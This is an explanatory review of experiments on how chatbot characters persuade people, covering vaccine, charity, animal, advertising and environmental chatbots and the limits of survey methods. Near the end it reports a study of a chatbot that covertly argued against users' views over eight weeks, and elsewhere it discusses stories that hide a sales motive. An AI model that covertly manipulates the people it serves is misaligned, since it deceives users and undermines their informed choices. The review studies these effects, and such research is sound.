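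The most important difference between the two HPV trials may be the parents they recruited. In the Chinese trial, 73% were willing to vaccinate their daughters at the start. Willingness then fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them, even though the researchers automatically counted everyone who had booked as strongly willing. The chatbot seems to have helped willing parents book without persuading reluctant ones. The other trial recruited mostly reluctant parents, who needed more persuading before they would book.

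The chatbot in the Chinese trial offered two personas, a vaccine expert and a nurse who used simpler, more conversational language. Among parents who used the nurse, 9.6% vaccinated or booked, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the expert. However, parents chose the persona themselves, and the nurse group included people who had tried both, so that group may have been keener to find out about the vaccine.

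A trial could separate persuasion from practical help by giving its leaflet and chatbot groups the same reminders and help with booking. The American-led trial's team hopes to test chatbots that schedule appointments, send reminders and contact clinicians, according to Penn Engineering. University of Maryland researchers plan to compare another HPV chatbot with a standard CDC pamphlet online, then test it in Baltimore clinics, Maryland Today reports.

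## Experiments that make the chatbot more or less human-like

In the HPV trial, the chatty chatbot raised parents' intentions no more than the plainer one did. Sehgal and colleagues assigned the style at random, so their comparison is better evidence about friendliness than OceanChat's character ratings. Other researchers have randomly varied chatbots' names, pictures, emotional language and life stories.

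### What random assignment can and cannot show

A trial can randomly assign people to use a chatbot without randomly assigning how human-like it is. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who saw their chatbot as more human also reported that it had affected their social lives more. But a strong desire for company may explain both, by making people more likely to see the chatbot as human and to feel changed by talking to it.

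Randomly giving half the users a chatbot with a name and a life story removes this problem, because lonely people are as likely to get either version. But any effect doesn't necessarily come from the chatbot seeming human, because a feature can influence people in several ways:

effect on outcome = (effect on perceived human-likeness × slope) + effect through other routes

The slope is how much the outcome changes for each extra point of perceived human-likeness. The experiment measures how changing the chatbot's design affects both the outcome and perceived human-likeness. Because the design could also affect the outcome in other ways, estimating the slope requires an assumption, usually that the design affects the outcome only through perceived human-likeness.

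Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, showed 536 people in China one of two AI presenters giving the same advice about sleep. The more human-like version increased social presence, the feeling of being with somebody. People who felt more of it found the presenter more credible and trusted the advice more. But Huo and colleagues point out that they randomised only the presenter, so the links between social presence, credibility and trust are associations between answers given at the same time. The two videos differed in length, wording, gestures and the realism of the avatar, so the gain in social presence can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

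### A horse with and without feelings

Li, Patwari and Lee (2024), in *Wild Narratives*, had 240 people chat with a fictional horse about the first time it wore a saddle and bit and carried a rider. They varied whether the horse used emotional language, whether it added horse-face emojis, and whether it appeared as "Strider" with a photograph of a horse or as "Horse Bot" with a picture of a robot. The combinations made eight versions, with 30 people each.

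The table shows average scores from 1 to 5, without and with each feature.

| Outcome | Emotional language | Emojis | Name and photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling for the horse | 3.20 to 3.63 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Understanding its point of view | 3.92 to 4.12 | 4.13 to 3.92 | n.s. |
| Attitudes to how people treat horses | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| Willingness to sign a petition about riding gear | 3.66 to 3.93 | n.s. | n.s. |

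Emotional language made people more likely to see the chatbot as human-like and increased both kinds of empathy. The emojis made it harder to see things from the horse's point of view. Some participants liked them, but others said they made a painful story seem less serious. The name and photo had no detectable effect, even on whether people felt they were talking to a horse, a human or a robot.

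The gain in willingness to sign is about 0.27 SD (p ≈ 0.046), but this comes from one of 12 such tests and would not be significant after correction for multiple testing. The lack of an effect on attitudes is also uncertain, because with 120 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 SD.

Emotional language also changed what people learned. With it, the horse described "a sharp, searing pain" on its back and called the bit a nasty thing that it wanted to get rid of, while without it, the horse said only that the bit could not be removed. Pain is a reason to sign a petition about riding gear, whoever reports it, so this extra information, rather than human-likeness, could explain the whole effect. A version in which a vet described the same pain would help to separate these explanations.

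Li and colleagues also compared people by what they thought the chatbot resembled. Those who chose a horse had more favourable attitudes than those who chose a robot and were more willing to sign (4.07 against 3.58), a gap of 0.51 SD, or nearly twice the effect of emotional language. Those who chose a human did not differ significantly from those who chose a robot on either measure. The comparison therefore favours a convincing horse over a human-like one, but this evidence is weaker because people who already sympathise with horses may find a talking one more believable.

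The experiment cannot support Li and colleagues' broader conclusion that such chatbots improve attitudes towards animals, because every participant talked with a version of the horse and answered questions about horses only afterwards. They acknowledge that no group received the same story in a book or film. The results therefore compare eight horse chatbots with one another and don't show whether any of them would do better than static text.

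### When a machine-like profile does best

Sun, Chen and Sundar (2024), in *Chatbot ads with a human touch*, tested human-likeness along with interactivity and storytelling, two other features of a character like OceanChat's whale. In January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, they showed 414 adults a chatbot advertising a product. Its profile looked human or machine-like, its messages were more or less interactive, and its advertisement either told a story or gave product details and statistics.

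Greater interactivity improved attitudes towards the chatbot and the advertisement. It also raised intentions towards the product, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. Stories helped by absorbing people. But Sun and colleagues also found a three-way interaction, meaning that how two features work together depends on the third.

The invented averages below show how this can happen. They are ratings of an advertisement on a scale from 1 to 7, chosen so that the same versions score highest and lowest as in the experiment.

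| Profile and interactivity | Factual advertisement | Story | Advantage of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-like, low | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Machine-like, high | 4.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Human-like, low | 3.8 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Human-like, high | 4.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

With the machine-like profile, interactivity raises the story's advantage from 0 to 1 point. With the human-like profile, interactivity makes no difference to it. The three-way interaction is the gap between those two changes:

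(1.0 − 0.0) − (0.5 − 0.5) = 1.0

In the real experiment, people liked the advertisement most when an interactive, machine-like chatbot told a story, and least when a less interactive, human-like chatbot listed facts. Sun and colleagues attribute the success of the storytelling chatbot to social presence. The fact-listing chatbot may have done worst because its human face led people to expect a proper conversation, so its rigid replies disappointed them. People expect little from a chatbot that looks like a machine.

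The finding needs to be replicated before designers rely on it. Estimating the interaction means adding and subtracting the averages of eight groups of about 52 people, which gives a standard error of about 0.39 SD, four times that of a comparison between two halves of the sample. Only an estimate of about 0.8 SD or more would be significant, so a significant estimate is probably too large. The main outcome was also people's opinion of an advertisement, which is only indirect evidence of what they would buy.

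Like the combination that worked best, OceanChat's whale told a story and replied without pretending to be a person. The result therefore gives some reason to think a character can be persuasive without looking human, though people may judge a talking animal and a machine by different standards.

### Two chatbots that asked for donations

Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, tested the effect of giving a chatbot a name and a backstory. Students visited a mock-up of an animal charity's website and talked with its chatbot, whose messages were typed from a script by a researcher in another room. For some students, the chatbot had a robot avatar, introduced itself as Benji and said it had worked in animal rescue for two years. For the others, it only said hello and asked how they were. Both versions then made either an emotional appeal about an injured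 cat or a logical one with statistics, and asked students how much of a $10 raffle prize they would donate if they won.

The chatbot's name and backstory had no detectable effect on donations. This is weak evidence that they make no difference, because 82% of the 76 participants offered the full $10 and could not have given more. The average donation was $8.66, and with about 38 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about $1.90 or more. The researchers also removed ten other people who failed a check on whether they had noticed the chatbot's features, which could bias the comparison.

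Novozhilova and colleagues conclude that Benji seemed more human, but only "mindlessly", meaning without people consciously thinking of it as human. Their data don't clearly support this. Ratings on direct questions, such as whether the chatbot was human-like or machine-like, did not change significantly. The mindless measure used ratings of traits such as likeable, friendly and exciting, which are closer to likeability than to human-likeness.

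The statistics are also puzzling, because the researchers interpret two negative coefficients for Benji's features in opposite directions. They read −1.69 on the mindless measure as an increase and −1.36 on general impressions of the chatbot as a decrease. Neither number is an overall effect, because Benji's effect can also vary with the type of appeal in the model. When the researchers compared the two chatbots separately for each appeal, the differences on the mindless measure were not significant (p = 0.10 and 0.09). The published figures would fit Benji scoring about half a point lower with one appeal and about half a point higher with the other, so the two differences nearly cancel out.

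In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) ran a larger donation experiment with 344 people from Britain and the European Union. They varied two parts of a character's appeal, the chatbot's tone and the images shown before the chat, but not how human-like the chatbot was. Participants first saw a happy image of a polar bear with cubs, a distressing one, or no image. They then chatted for three minutes with an optimistic or pessimistic GPT-4o chatbot that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity.

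People trusted the optimistic chatbot more than the pessimistic one, felt closer to it, and thought it more competent and benevolent. They gave an average of €5.42 out of €10 after talking with the optimistic chatbot and €4.82 after talking with the pessimistic one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The money was virtual, so the gift was closer to a stated intention than to a real donation.

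The images had no detectable effect on trust, but people who saw either image gave €0.97 less than those who saw none (p = 0.02) and reported less empathy with the cause. Genç and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt manipulated, or found the polar bears a cliché. The images made no significant difference in a second task, where people divided another €10 between this charity and one they already supported.

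### Does seeming human change what people do?

These experiments suggest that a character's features often change how people see it, but less reliably change what people intend to do or how much they give. Perceptions may still matter. If a feature works only by changing a perception, its effect on the outcome will usually be smaller than its effect on the perception, and small experiments are likely to miss it.

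The donation experiment illustrates this. Optimism raised closeness to the chatbot by roughly 0.25 SD, judging by the published test results. Closeness explained 24% of the variation in giving, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.49. If the whole correlation were causal, optimism would raise donations through closeness by

0.25 × 0.49 ≈ 0.12 SD

or about €0.45. The observed difference was €0.60, with an approximate interval from −€0.2 to €1.4. The result is therefore compatible with closeness being a strong influence on giving and with it having no influence at all. To detect an effect of 0.12 SD reliably, the researchers would have needed over 1,000 people with each tone, and they had about 170.

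*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the necessary size. Its 2,400 participants, from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a name and a human icon, wrote informally, varied its response speed, and showed warmth and interest in the user. The least human-like version had a robot icon and wrote in a neutral, factual style.

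The researchers chose these features partly from an earlier survey of 1,100 people in ten countries. When asked what made a chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their perspective and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when a question suggested it. This may help explain why adding a name and photo made so little difference for the horse character.

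The most human-like version scored 0.386 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, or about 0.3 SD. The researchers measured trust with a game with real incentives, in which people decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The two groups entrusted almost exactly the same amount (d = 0.002), and the researchers could rule out a difference of 0.2 SD in either direction.

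The interval around that result extends only about 0.11 SD each way. If human-likeness were as strongly linked to trust as closeness was to giving in the donation experiment, the gain should have been about 0.16 SD, so the data are evidence against a link that strong. The link could still be weaker, or it could be strong but offset by another feature, for instance if people disliked waiting for slower replies.

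People wrote more messages to the more human-like chatbot (d = 0.25). That could matter for persuasion, because a character that keeps people talking can make more arguments. But this experiment involved no attempt to persuade, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call for tests that do. The effects also seemed to differ between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in a more human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one that looked human without being warm. With about 100 people per version in each country, these differences are only suggestive.

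*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 people. AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. In the political experiments described earlier, an AI label barely affected how much people changed their views. Knowing that a partner is a machine may therefore make people feel less close to it without making its arguments less persuasive, although no single experiment here measured both closeness and persuasion.

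The whale study is the main exception to the pattern, since the avatar of an unnamed woman influenced product choices more than the text chatbot did. A face and a voice may influence people more than a name or an emoji, and the chatbots in the horse, Benji, polar bear and six-country experiments all communicated in text. But the spoken and typed conversations in the whale study also differed in other ways, so it doesn't show that human-likeness caused the avatar's greater influence.

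Meta-analyses are more favourable to human-like design. *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* (Yanxia, Shijia and Yuyang, 2023) combined 82 samples from 42 articles and found that human-like design improved customers' responses overall, though the effect depended on the service outcome, the chatbot's gender and the source of the sample. *Bridging the trust gap* pooled correlations from 40 publications and found that people who saw chatbots as more human-like also trusted them more.

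The second result does not contradict the six-country experiment. Pooling 40 studies makes the correlation more precise, but it does not remove the bias that arises if people who like technology tend to give high ratings for both human-likeness and trust. Customer service is also an easier setting than persuasion, because most customers already want the help the chatbot offers.

### Stories that make a sales pitch harder to notice

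The Institute for Public Relations reports that in the advertising experiment by Sun and colleagues, the story versions also made people less aware that the advertiser was trying to persuade them. People who don't recognise a sales pitch have less reason to discount it, look for what it leaves out or compare other products.

Stories may reduce awareness mainly when the alternative is an obvious list of selling points. The BenoZenad story did not reduce it compared with the bullet points, but neither text was an advertisement, so there was less of a sales pitch to hide.

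People also can't reliably spot a persuasive chatbot from their impression of it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested a chatbot designed to shift people's moral judgements. The 53 participants who rated it did not find it significantly more convincing or significantly less likeable than a control chatbot. The researchers conclude that participants were unaware of its influence. This goes slightly beyond what the ratings show, because someone can like two chatbots equally and still suspect that one was designed to persuade them. But the ratings do suggest that asking people how convincing a character seemed is a poor way to find out whether it changed their minds.

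Being less aware of a character's persuasive purpose does little harm when the character promotes something the user already wants. Someone who already hopes to use less plastic loses little by becoming absorbed in a whale's story and forgetting that the whale is there to encourage them. The risk is greater if a bottle company runs the whale character. It could tell the same story about the warming sea and then recommend the company's new "ocean-friendly" bottle, when the user would do better to keep the one they have. The story would make the user less wary when they had reason to be careful, and the character's likeability would not alert them to the company's motive.

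To recognise this conflict, users would need to be told who runs the character and what it is supposed to achieve, not only that the whale is an AI. Disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but it is uncertain whether such disclosure would protect someone absorbed in a character's story.

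## What a survey taken in one sitting can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on AI characters comes from people who answer some questions, receive a message, and answer the same questions again a few minutes later. Two study designs use this routine. In a before-and-after study, one group answers twice and the researchers report how the answers changed. In a controlled experiment, the researchers compare randomly assigned groups and use the earlier answers only to adjust that comparison. The text game about stigmatised jobs was a before-and-after study, and OceanChat was a controlled experiment. The most serious objections to before-and-after studies don't apply to OceanChat, but several others do.

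### What a control group removes

A change between people's answers before and after a message includes the effect of the message and of everything else that moves their answers. One such influence is regression to the mean, in which people who give unusually high answers the first time tend to give lower ones later.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had reason to expect regression to the mean, because they included only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100. In their second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed the theory with an AI, and by 1.4 points among people who talked with it about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Subtracting the control group's change therefore reduces the apparent effect by only about a tenth. In the whale study, by contrast, people who had no conversation improved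 by more than half as much as the whale group. Researchers can't know the size of this correction in advance, so they need a control group to measure it.

A control group removes an influence from the comparison only if that influence is equally strong in every group. Answering the same questionnaire twice, for example, affects everyone in much the same way, so the control group accounts for it. But a whale character that ends by asking people to protect the sea also shows them which answers are wanted, more than a page of facts does, and a control group can't remove that difference. A survey taken in one sitting also can't show whether an effect will last or whether people will do what they said they would, even with a control group.

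### Guessing the desired answer

Demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess what a researcher hopes to find. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes a framework by Corneille and Lush in which participants must not only guess the aim but also want to comply and have a way to do so. It also cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson (2019) with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects.

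De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, found slightly more cause for concern. Across 11 standard tasks, hints about the expected answer shifted responses by about 0.13 SD on average. They consider this modest, which is fair for many experiments. But it is about as large as the usual advantage of a story over facts, and about three quarters of OceanChat's gain in intentions, if that gain was 0.17 SD.

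Two chatbot experiments provide more direct evidence on whether participants were trying to please the researchers. If they were, announcing the AI's aim should have increased its effect. Costello and colleagues told some people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points among people who weren't told. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points or more, so it could have missed a moderate demand effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people the chatbot's instructions made it less persuasive on all 60 issues. This is also the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted to please the researchers, although annoyance at the concealment may have outweighed that wish.

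*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) used voting records to identify people who gave flattering answers. The researchers asked some Americans to follow particular social media creators. 73% of participants guessed that the study was partly about the creators' effect on political attitudes. About 28% said they had voted in the 2024 election when they had not. Yet the effects on political positions were nearly identical for these people and for those who reported their voting accurately.

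This evidence makes politeness an unlikely explanation for large effects, but politeness could still contribute to small ones. None of these experiments involved a character that pleads on its own behalf. A participant who has just promised a whale character to carry a refillable bottle may feel rude giving a different answer in the survey. OceanChat's clearest gain was in intentions to make the kind of personal change the animals had asked for, which is consistent with either real persuasion or a wish to please. Ending the page of facts with the same request would make the comparison fairer.

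### Consistency and the top of the scale

People may also repeat an earlier answer because they remember it and want to appear consistent. This makes a real effect look smaller, so it is a bigger problem for studies that find no effect than for those that find a gain. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an experiment on automated nuclear weapons, justifies repeating its questions by citing Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), who found similar effects in designs with and without repeated measurement. Their estimates were much more precise when people answered more than once.

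A different problem arises when people start near the top of a scale. Suppose half the participants rate their intention to avoid plastic at 60 out of 100 and the other half at 95, and that a page of facts is strong enough to add 5 points and a conversation 10. The people at 60 rise to 65 after the facts or 70 after the conversation. The people at 95 reach 100 after either one, so the average gap between the messages is 2.5 points instead of 5.

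Random assignment does not remove this distortion, because both groups contain people near the top of the scale. The distortion is worse when researchers compare two good messages than when they compare one message with none. In this example, the conversation's measured advantage over no message falls by a quarter, from 10 points to 7.5, while its advantage over the facts falls by half. A ceiling can therefore make formats look equally good when they are not.

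### How quickly effects fade

A survey taken within minutes of a message measures its effect when it is probably near its strongest. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a longer follow-up, in which 2,782 people rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The HPV chatbots' effects on parents' intentions also shrank by more than half within 15 days.

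The researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people giving the answers they thought were expected. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't show how much of the 11 points that were lost was real persuasion that wore off and how much was politeness that ended with the session.

The gap between formats can also change as their effects fade. If a conversation and a page of text both kept 40% of their effects after a month, an initial gap of 0.13 SD would shrink to about 0.05 SD. If the conversation's effect faded more slowly, the gap could hold steady or grow. A survey taken in one sitting can't show which happens.

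### Why last week's plastic use could not change

OceanChat asked people about their use of single-use plastic over the past week, both before and after the message, and the conversation made no detectable difference (0.018, p = 0.741). Pataranutaporn and colleagues had expected this, and suggest that changing the answer so soon would have caused cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A simpler reason is that the week was already over when the conversation began, so the result doesn't show whether the conversation changed what people did afterwards.

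People's steady answers suggest that they did not adjust everything they said to please the whale. This is only weak evidence against demand effects, because exaggerating a plan is easier than contradicting a figure given minutes earlier.

### From intention to behaviour

The standard estimate of how much a change in intentions changes behaviour comes from *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006), which pooled 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 SD and behaviour by 0.36 SD, a little over half as much. In 11 experiments on physical activity, Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found that intentions rose by 0.45 SD and behaviour by 0.15 SD, only a third as much.

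If OceanChat's gain in intentions was 0.17 SD, these two ratios imply a change in behaviour of about 0.06 to 0.09 SD. This estimate is rough because many of the programmes in these meta-analyses did more than deliver one short message, and some may have changed behaviour without changing intentions first.

Newer evidence gives reason to doubt any fixed ratio. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a petition as signed only if a person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and clicked to sign. Talking with a persuasive AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition did not reliably produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

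Those correlations are imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. The approximate intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The results for learning are harder to attribute to chance. In the first experiment, versions that people felt taught them more also raised support for the petition more (r = 0.87), but they did not lead to more signatures (r = −0.15). The second experiment produced the same pattern. Both experiments measured support, which is an attitude, rather than a stated plan to sign, so they don't show how well such a plan would have predicted signing.

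Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A check by the researchers indicated that supporters' attitudes did not change less simply because their ratings had reached the top of the scale. If the same is true of plastic, the people most likely to start buying refills after meeting a whale character are those who already rate their concern at 95 out of 100, and an attitude survey would record almost no change in them.

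### Why researchers ask first anyway

Asking people the same question before the message has a large benefit, because it removes most of the differences that have nothing to do with the message. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

d is the effect in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the earlier and later answers. 1.96 comes from the usual 0.05 significance threshold, and 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

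Without an earlier answer from each participant, researchers need 15.68 ÷ 0.0169, or about 930 people per group, to detect an effect of 0.13 SD. If they ask one additional question to get that earlier answer, and it correlates at 0.9 with the later one, they can multiply the 930 by 1 − r², which is 0.19. They then need only about 176 people per group, roughly 750 fewer.

A correlation that high is plausible for questions repeated within one sitting. OceanChat's regression explained 79% of the variation in intentions, mostly through earlier answers, which implies a correlation of at most 0.89 between earlier and later answers. With about 250 people per format, the experiment could reliably detect differences in intentions as small as about 0.11 SD. It measured product choice only after the message, and the regression for product choice explained just 19% of the variation, so the smallest difference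 it could reliably detect was about 0.23 SD. This may partly explain why the evidence on product choice is weaker.

Some of the high correlation may come from people repeating their first answers, and if so, asking first also shrinks the effect. But even if the desire to be consistent halved the effect from 0.13 SD to 0.065, the experiment would need four times as many people, about 705 per group, which is still fewer than the 930 needed without asking first. Asking the first questions several days earlier, as the HPV trial did, makes the answers harder to remember, though the correlation is then usually lower.

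If people exaggerate their intentions after talking with the whale, a larger or more efficient experiment will measure the exaggerated intentions more precisely but will not correct the bias.

### Real donations and eight weeks of ordinary use

Researchers can observe behaviour even in a single sitting. In the final experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people discussed the charity Save the Children by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked with a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more.

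A real donation is better evidence than a stated willingness to donate, but the participants had only just received the pound and knew that the researchers would see what they did with it. When the researchers gave them another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human fundraisers had a detectable effect on the new donation. Effects on observed behaviour can therefore be as short-lived as effects on survey answers. The experiment compared AI with human fundraisers and included no written appeal, so it cannot show whether conversation persuades people more than text.

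Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

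Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

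The contrast doesn't show that open persuasion is inherently stronger. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect may have had less time to fade. But how often people encounter a persuasive chatbot also affects how much it changes views overall. OceanChat's participants talked to the whale as part of a paid study. If an aquarium offered the same whale on its website and one visitor in ten chose to talk to it, an effect of 0.17 SD among those who talked would average 0.017 SD across all visitors.

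### An experiment that would answer the question

No experiment described so far separates the effect of the story from the effect of the conversation while also matching the content and recording what people do. An experiment with six groups could do all of this. The same whale would address the reader in writing in every group, so neither its character nor its voice could explain differences between the groups.

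| | Page of text | Someone else's transcript | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The whale lists facts about plastic | A participant's conversation about the facts | The whale discusses the same facts |
| Story | The whale tells its story, including those facts | A participant's conversation about the story | The whale tells the story and discusses it |

Every version would use the same claims and end with the same request. Each person in a transcript group would read the conversation of a randomly chosen person from the corresponding live group, displayed for as long as the original conversation lasted. Because both people would see the same words for the same amount of time, any advantage of the live conversation would have to come from taking part in it, either because typing replies is persuasive or because the whale answers the participant's own concerns. If the transcript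 persuaded people more than the page did, that would suggest that the additional material or the dialogue form made the difference.

Costello and colleagues found that a single AI message, tailored to the person's belief, achieved about 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. The remaining fifth might come from the exchange, from the additional evidence in a longer discussion, or from chance. A transcript group would help to separate the first two explanations, and a larger sample would reduce the uncertainty due to chance.

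The main outcome could be whether participants use a voucher for a shop that sells refills. Everyone would receive one, with a personal code that the till records. Using it would take a trip and some money, away from the survey. The records would also cover people who never returned to answer questions. Half the participants in the experiment by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did not come back after two months. Even within one sitting, 5.1% of people in the dialogue group of *Just the Facts* dropped out, compared with 0.8% of those who received the single message.

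If 20% of transcript readers and 24% of people in live conversations used the voucher, the experiment would need about 1,680 people in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each format includes a facts group and a story group, so each of the six groups would need about 840 people, or about 5,000 in total. Testing whether conversation helps a story more than it helps a list of facts would take about four times as many people, if that difference were also 4 percentage points.

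The researchers would also need to use several versions of the story and the facts, and to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as practically equal. Two months later, they could ask everyone about their plastic use over the past week, and this time the answers could reflect a change in behaviour.
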